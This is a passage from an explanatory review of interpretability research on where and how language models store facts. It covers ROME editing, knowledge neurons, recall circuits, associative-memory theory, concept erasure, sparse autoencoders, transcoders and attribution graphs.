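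Meng and colleagues computed the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short texts that end in the subject. They found the value $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for an output vector that, when the layer adds it, makes the model predict the new attribute while keeping its predictions after "[subject] is a" roughly the same. The value is therefore chosen for its effect on the model's predictions rather than read from the weights.

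The method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng and colleagues tested it by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time:

| Method | New attribute more likely than the true one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Similar subjects keep their true attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
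| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model credited Curie with the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, an error it also made before the edit. Human judges found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact than text from the second kind of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The researchers also warn that an edited model will make up plausible details that have no basis.

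A ROME edit changes nearly all of the matrix's roughly 10 million entries, as most rank-one changes do. It is easy to recognize because every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify which layer someone has edited with ROME, and uses the edited matrix to identify which relation the edit concerned.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

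On average, ROME worked best at the location identified by causal tracing. Edits carried over to reworded prompts most reliably when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had understood both where and how GPT-2 XL stores facts.

The match disappears when one looks at individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. Hase and colleagues then used ROME on every fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new attribute's probability each edit achieved:

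$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a strong tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite than other facts (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers there was no relation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

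These scores were so close to the maximum that they varied little within a layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. They also designed a task that copies the tracing set-up, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer when noise is added to the subject of the prompt. Tracing helped most on that task, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

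The residual stream helps explain this result. Suppose that layer 5 adds two units of the "Paris" direction at the token "France". An edit to layer 9 can subtract those two units and add three units of "Rome". The model then answers "Rome", although layer 5 still adds the same two units of "Paris". Hase and colleagues state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it supplied the fact before the edit. Some later work skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B at the default layer set by a software library.

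The edits also don't carry over reliably to related prompts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. Given "Rome is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Italy". They also changed the person who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still named the dentist for "tooth pain". They cite an earlier evaluation that tested whether edits change the facts that follow from them. For example, after an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods scored about 50% on such questions, compared with 90% on simple rewordings.

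The toothache failure is more damaging than the Ottawa one. A model may well store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" in separate weights, and Meng and colleagues had already said that changing both takes two edits. But ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, so it can find the key for "toothache" and miss the one for "tooth pain", even though the fact is the same.

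### Knowledge neurons

An older proposal was much more precise about where facts are. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides of them. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they gave each MLP neuron the score

$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

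where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of "Dublin" with the activation fixed at $w$. The integral adds up the effects of raising the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps. It therefore equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the probability that zero ablation of the neuron would remove. If "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

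Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most wordings of a fact. They adjusted the cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact lay between 2 and 5, so the final average of 4.13 reflects that choice more than it reflects BERT. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared only 0.09. The two neurons for Ireland's capital fired strongly on sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and weakly on some that only mention Dublin and Ireland.

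Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this doubled the model's perplexity on the erased facts and raised it by only 1% on other facts. For places of work, it raised perplexity on other facts by 10%.

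The method did poorly in GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues tried a version of it on their false facts, the model rated the new attribute as more likely than the true one in 28.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2% without any edit. The two groups also found facts in different places. Most of the neurons in BERT were in the top layers, while causal tracing pointed to the middle layers. These results may be compatible, because Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, and the tracing result concerns the subject's last token.

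More basically, the search may not find facts at all. When Niu and colleagues ran it on grammar in BERT, it led to one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". A typical fact leads to about as few neurons, in the same layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "both", "several" and "scattered", the last of which usually comes before a plural noun but can go with a singular one. However, the suppression flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

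Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. The search finds a handful of neurons for a rule of grammar as readily as for the capital of Ireland, and the model's answers mostly stay the same without them. So most of what determines the answer must lie outside those neurons, whether or not the patterns they store count as knowledge.

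### Recall in three steps

Neither method follows the fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this for about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Applied to "The capital of France is", their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers at "France" add many attributes of France to the residual stream.
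2. Attention heads bring the relation, "capital of", to the last position.
3. Later heads at the last position attend to "France" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In a late layer, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same with attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that projection onto the vocabulary is unreliable in early layers, but that alone is unlikely to explain the steady rise.

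To see when information reaches the end of the prompt, researchers prevented the last position from attending to certain words, over several layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect came in later layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

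The third step contradicts the idea that MLP layers alone hold facts. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the right answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before an attention layer extracted the answer this way, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token. Geva and colleagues then read the heads' weights with the token tables of Dar and colleagues. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's table had the answer among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such entries, and a single head could hold hundreds.

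On this account, "Paris" depends on at least two sets of weights: the MLP weights that add it at "France" along with much other information, and the attention weights that extract it. This combines two of the routes the transformer's equations allow. The account also fits Elhelo and Geva's later experiment, in which removing a set of heads made Pythia 12B fail on every capital. But it is incomplete, because nearly a third of the facts showed no extraction by attention.

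Which parts of a model store facts also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are key to recalling facts in GPT-type models, but finds that newer, Qwen-based models rely more on attention layers. Finding where GPT-2 stores a fact therefore does not show where a newer model stores it.

### Looking up athletes

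Geva and colleagues argue that early MLP layers turn a name into a list of attributes, but they don't explain how the weights do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work that out for one narrow task. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes, each of whom played baseball, basketball or American football.

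The researchers first removed the parts of the model that weren't needed for the task. In what remains, the first two attention layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the last name. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then process the sum of the two token embeddings, and a linear classifier can read the sport from the resulting residual stream. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, so it still contained most of the lookup.

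Nanda and colleagues then tested ideas about what the 50,000 neurons do. They found that the neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving input that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining. This contradicts the simplest idea, which was that single neurons detect a combination of names and write the sport directly, like the France neuron in the first example.

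Nanda and colleagues next proposed that the first few layers scramble each pair of names into a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, and that the remaining layers use these vectors to look up the sport. If the first stage only scrambled names, a classifier trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on new ones until the second stage began. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily from the first of the five layers. This rules out a clean division between the stages, but they could still overlap. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up on understanding how the lookup works. They recommended treating these layers as a table whose outputs are worth studying, even if its inner workings may not be.

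The fourth post in the series, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also explains why there might be nothing to find. It distinguishes two kinds of property that an input can have. Some, such as a vertical edge in a picture, are shared by many inputs. Others, such as being LeBron James, single out one input. A task is pure memorization if only the second kind helps to predict the answer. When the task is to recall an athlete's sport, nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" indicates basketball, and knowing George Brett's sport doesn't help to predict Duncan's.

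A circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps and gives the meaning of each step's result. The argument is that in pure memorization, no general property of the input helps to produce the answer, so there is no reason for an intermediate result to represent one. It can only be a mixture of individual cases, such as a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through the list. Listing these outputs describes the neuron exactly, but it only repeats the lookup table. Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and these were no easier to interpret.

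The argument is strong for arbitrary facts, but it has two limits. First, it doesn't show that the weights must be unreadable, since a model could devote one neuron to each athlete. Nanda and colleagues reply that this would be inefficient and that nothing in training favors it. They also admit that they studied far fewer facts than neurons, which leaves many ways to fit the data. Second, most facts aren't purely arbitrary. The plural of an English noun usually ends in "s", and only exceptions such as "children" need memorizing. Even for athletes, a name's cultural origin may be a weak clue to the sport. A network may represent such rules where they help, and researchers can look for them.

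### How one matrix holds more facts than it has dimensions

If the weights of many facts overlap, it may seem surprising that a model recalls any of them correctly. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a mathematical answer. Let each subject $x$ have a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$ of length one. Write $f(x)$ for the right answer to $x$. One can store $N$ associations by adding up one rank-one piece for each:

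$$W=\sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}$$

Applying this matrix to the subject $x$ gives

$$We_x=u_{f(x)}+\sum_{x'\neq x}(e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other stored facts, each contributing in proportion to how much its subject overlaps with $x$. We decode the result by taking its dot product with each answer vector and choosing the answer with the largest product.

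The right answer scores about 1. Each stored fact adds the product of two overlaps to a wrong answer's score. In $d$ dimensions, a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so each product is about $1/d$. These products have random signs and largely cancel, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt N/d$. Recall works as long as this sum is small compared with 1.

For a matrix with GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a million facts, each with its own answer, the interference is about 0.08. The largest of a million wrong scores would typically be about 0.4, well below 1. With ten million facts, the interference would be about 0.26, and the largest wrong score would typically exceed 1. If all the subject vectors had to be at right angles to one another, the matrix could store at most 12,288 facts. It can store more because the vectors can overlap. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow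 almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights, and that an MLP layer can store about as many facts for its size.

The result requires each subject to have its own answer. If many subjects share an answer, as athletes who play the same sport do, interference on that answer builds up, and the capacity of a single matrix can fall to as little as $d$.

Nichani and colleagues also consider a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. They prove that, under some conditions on its dimensions, the transformer can be perfectly accurate if *either* its attention weights or its MLP weights are numerous enough, up to logarithmic factors. Either set of weights can therefore store the facts, and the task doesn't determine which one does. This is consistent with the difference between GPT-type and Qwen models, but the theory covers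 only a single layer with random embeddings, and nobody has shown that it explains that difference.

During training, a simplified version of this transformer goes through a stage in which it uses only the relation. Asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would give probabilities for capitals in general. It would learn to connect the answer to France later.

Each weight in such a matrix is a sum with one term for every fact. Setting one weight to zero slightly disturbs every fact without removing any, so ablating single weights can't locate a fact. Each fact corresponds to a rank-one piece of the matrix, $u_{f(x)}e_x^{\top}$, but singular value decomposition can't recover these pieces because there are far more of them than dimensions. ROME avoids this problem by running the model on the subject to obtain the key.

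### Erasing facts and concepts

Recent work on removing information from weights mostly targets something larger than a single fact. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* separates memorized content from general abilities by how much the average loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. If only one training example in 10,000 depends on a direction, and disturbing it raises the loss on that example by 2 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats, so the loss is almost flat in that direction. Disturbing a direction used for general computation raises the average loss much more, because many examples depend on it. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorized content. The measure picks out rarely used directions as a group, including some unrelated to memorized text, so it doesn't identify the weights that store a particular fact.

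*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method for erasing one concept at a time from a model's weights. PISCES uses a second model to split the vectors of an MLP layer into features that people can interpret, then finds the features that belong to the concept and subtracts them from the weights. If a neuron's output column mixed a feature for the concept with one for closing brackets, PISCES would remove only the concept feature, whereas setting the column to zero would remove both.

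In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES lowered accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7%, a modest improvement on the leading alternatives. It made larger gains in avoiding side effects, with up to 31% better specificity, and its erasure was up to 38% more robust. These are the best results across the concepts tested, and typical results will be weaker. As with ROME, success shows that the edited weights can control the behaviour, but other weights may still hold some of the same information. The method also depends on having features that match what the layer writes.

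## Do features found in activations explain the weights?

PISCES can subtract a concept from the weights only after someone has found a feature for it. Researchers usually find features by training a second network on the model's activations. This method has produced some of the most detailed accounts of how a language model reaches an answer, but those accounts describe activations, and connecting them to particular weights takes further work.

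### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big]$$

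The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the second penalizes active features. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the directions for "France", "Tuesday" and the open bracket add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give the same vector for "France" as strengths of 2, 1 and 1. Both copies are perfect, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, where only "France" is active.

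Real autoencoders are much larger. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one with 16 million features. One feature responded to phrases about things being flawed, but many others had no clear pattern. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's copies of its activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

A feature found in activations describes what is present at one point in the model. To find out how the model computed it, a researcher has to trace it back through an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that an autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing the feature through all of them produces a circuit that is too large to use, or one that doesn't separate how the model behaves on a single input from how it behaves in general.

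### Transcoders and the weights between features

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It reads the layer's input and predicts the layer's output:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{minimize}\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-W_{\text{dec}}\,z-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big]$$

A transcoder is an MLP layer with many more neurons than the one it imitates, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that the transcoders' features were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

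The weights between features follow directly. If feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ reads the direction $e_t$, then $s$ adds

$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

to the input of $t$ at the same position. Only the strength $z_s$ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight, just like the one between two neurons. If a "Texas" feature is active at strength 3 and its virtual weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5.

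Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

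and training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\,\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $w_i^\ell$ strings together everything that feature $i$ writes. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. To get the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$, one adds up what $s$ writes to the layers before $t$ and takes the dot product with $e_t$.

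Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders because their features write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1.

The virtual weights are still hard to read on their own. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest links led to unrelated features, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute to interference. They got a more sensible list by weighting each link by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

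$$V'_{st}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

But some links with tiny virtual weights then rank near the top, so the ranking depends heavily on the text and less on the weights. The formula also handles suppressing links poorly, because two features that never fire together score zero even if one keeps the other off. Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* relies even less on the weights. It uses 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two newer models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B, and connects features that are active together, so its networks describe patterns of activity rather than weights.

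Virtual weights were easier to interpret for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten sums. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes sums that end in 5.

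The equations show that no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, which is why the model needs this intermediate feature. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If a feature is above its threshold on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above it on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

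### From Dallas to Austin

For an inference in ordinary text, Anthropic's researchers use an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and fix the attention shares and normalization at their values on that prompt. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error nodes, so that the substitute's output matches the original exactly. Features now affect one another linearly, and the link from $s$ to $t$ has the strength

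$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ includes the virtual weight and any paths through the fixed attention heads. The links into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. A graph can have millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output, and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote names of capitals. Both sets then feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on this chain.

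This describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the original model. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the capital-naming group, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and left "Texas" largely intact. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

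The swap experiment is a stricter test. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with some places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

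A model that had only memorized "Austin" as a response to "Dallas" would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento" here. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Haiku can look up a capital from its representation of a state. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this lookup rather than the shortcut.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their descriptions cover only a small fraction of the mechanism.

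One reason is that the transcoders are inaccurate. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average, and reproduces the MLP outputs with a squared error of 21.7%. The best one for a smaller 18-layer model has an error of 11.5%. When it replaced that model's MLP layers without error correction, the top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

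Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt. For one example, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence led back to an error node. Transcoders that write to a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers the scores further. In another example, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph did not help explain why the model refused.

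The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words, because it treats the attention shares as fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but doesn't show why the model attends to that word. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this behaviour in 2021, using the induction heads of much smaller models.

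Other groups can now make these graphs for models with downloadable weights, using the open-source package *circuit-tracer*. It computes the graphs from existing transcoders, and users can change features to test the result. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Which weights did the work?

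The links between features in the Dallas graph are computed from the transcoder's weights and the model's attention weights, with the attention patterns fixed as they were on that one prompt. The model's MLP weights aren't used, because the transcoder replaces them. A link from "Dallas" to "Texas" therefore means that some combination of MLP layers produces something like the "Texas" direction when "Dallas" is present. It doesn't identify the neurons or weights responsible, or even the layers, since one cross-layer feature can stand for neurons in many layers. The swap experiment doesn't identify them either, because it changes activations without changing any weights.

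The substitute may also reach the same output by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model of logical operations, where the correct circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement.

For example, suppose that layer 5 of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer 15 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each step. But a single "Dallas" feature in layer 5 could write "Texas" to layer 5 and "Austin" to layer 15. It would reproduce both outputs perfectly on this prompt, and the penalty would be about half as large because it roughly counts active features.

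This bias hides intermediate steps, so it can't explain why the Haiku graph contains a "Texas" step, but it could exaggerate the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the substitute predicts the effects of interventions on the real model. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers.

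### Feature splitting

Even a perfectly accurate transcoder wouldn't give a unique list of features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next. Larger transcoders split the concept into narrower features. In a related fault called absorption, specific features take over some of the cases a general feature would cover, so a feature for US cities may not fire on New York or Los Angeles.

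Splitting matters for the weights because it multiplies the links between features. If "Texas" is one feature and "say Austin" is another, one virtual weight represents the inference from one to the other. If each splits into ten features, the same inference involves up to a hundred virtual weights. The number depends on the size of the transcoder, even though the model is the same. Grouping the features by hand makes the description simple again, but it takes a lot of work, and different prompts may need different groups.

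### Features of random networks

A more basic worry is that features can look meaningful even when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. An LLM described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the text that activated them. It then judged, from the description alone, whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

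In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but in the smallest models random weights did worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawn anew each time a word appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

Features from random networks may be easy to describe because a random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words. Heap and colleagues found that these features did tend to fire on one or a few tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The study shows that a good description score is no evidence that a feature reflects anything the weights learned, but it doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless.

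Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained some autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B normally and, in others, held either the directions that features read or the ones they write at or near random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
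| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these "partly random" versions is less random than the term suggests. Each of its writing directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. Such a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature.

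The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify nearly all of them, but most of the methods failed to do so, and one found only 3 of the 3,200.

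### Using weights to say what a feature does

One reply is to stop judging features by the text that activates them, because that text can be misleading. From text alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead multiply a feature's directions by the weights of the original model. For a feature that reads $e$ and writes $d$, they list the tokens that activate it ($W_E^{\top}e$) and the tokens it promotes ($W_U d$), as Dar and colleagues did for neurons. They also compute what it adds to the queries and keys of each head in the next layer ($W_Q d$ and $W_K d$). (These formulas leave out normalization.)

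Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are spelled alike, have similar embeddings, and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. By this standard, an average of 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of tokens. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through each model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass.

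In the Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promote a coherent set of tokens, but over 50% do in the last layer. Features that *respond* to a coherent set are very common in its first layers and almost disappear after the first third. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't, which may be why the two kinds of feature are concentrated in different layers only in Llama.

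To test the readings, Liu and Deng removed semantic features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, each on a text that strongly activated it. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other features of equal length changed the logit of their own target token by 0.02 to 0.13. Some of this effect would occur in any network, because the residual stream carries a feature's output directly to the unembedding.

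The attention results add more, because attribution graphs leave out how heads choose where to attend. Liu and Deng used the query and key readings to identify features that should focus a head's attention on a few targets. Across tests, removing one of these features changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For features that should attract attention, the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

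This approach connects features to original weights, but only to the embedding, the unembedding and the next layer's queries and keys. It still leaves out the MLP weights that produced the feature. Liu and Deng also compared features within the same autoencoder, so their tests don't answer the question Heap and colleagues raised about random networks.

### Circuits made of neurons

The other reply is to use neurons instead of learned features. A neuron is part of the original model, and its input and output weights can be read directly, so a circuit of neurons can be traced without replacing the MLP layers and has no error nodes. Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as autoencoder features to account for Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb form, which is evidence against the usual objection that neuron circuits are too large.

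They scored a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone, and 0 for the fully ablated model, the faithfulness is 0.95.

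The result depended on how Arora and colleagues chose the neurons. When they used the integral that Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of features. With a method called RelP, the two were about the same size. RelP makes the network linear by holding attention, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed, then multiplies each activation by its gradient in that linear network. They used the linear network only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

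Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found instead that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave shorter paths. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only discarded weakly active neurons and didn't select neurons by their effect on the output. Both findings can be true, because a small circuit can still consist of units that are hard to describe.

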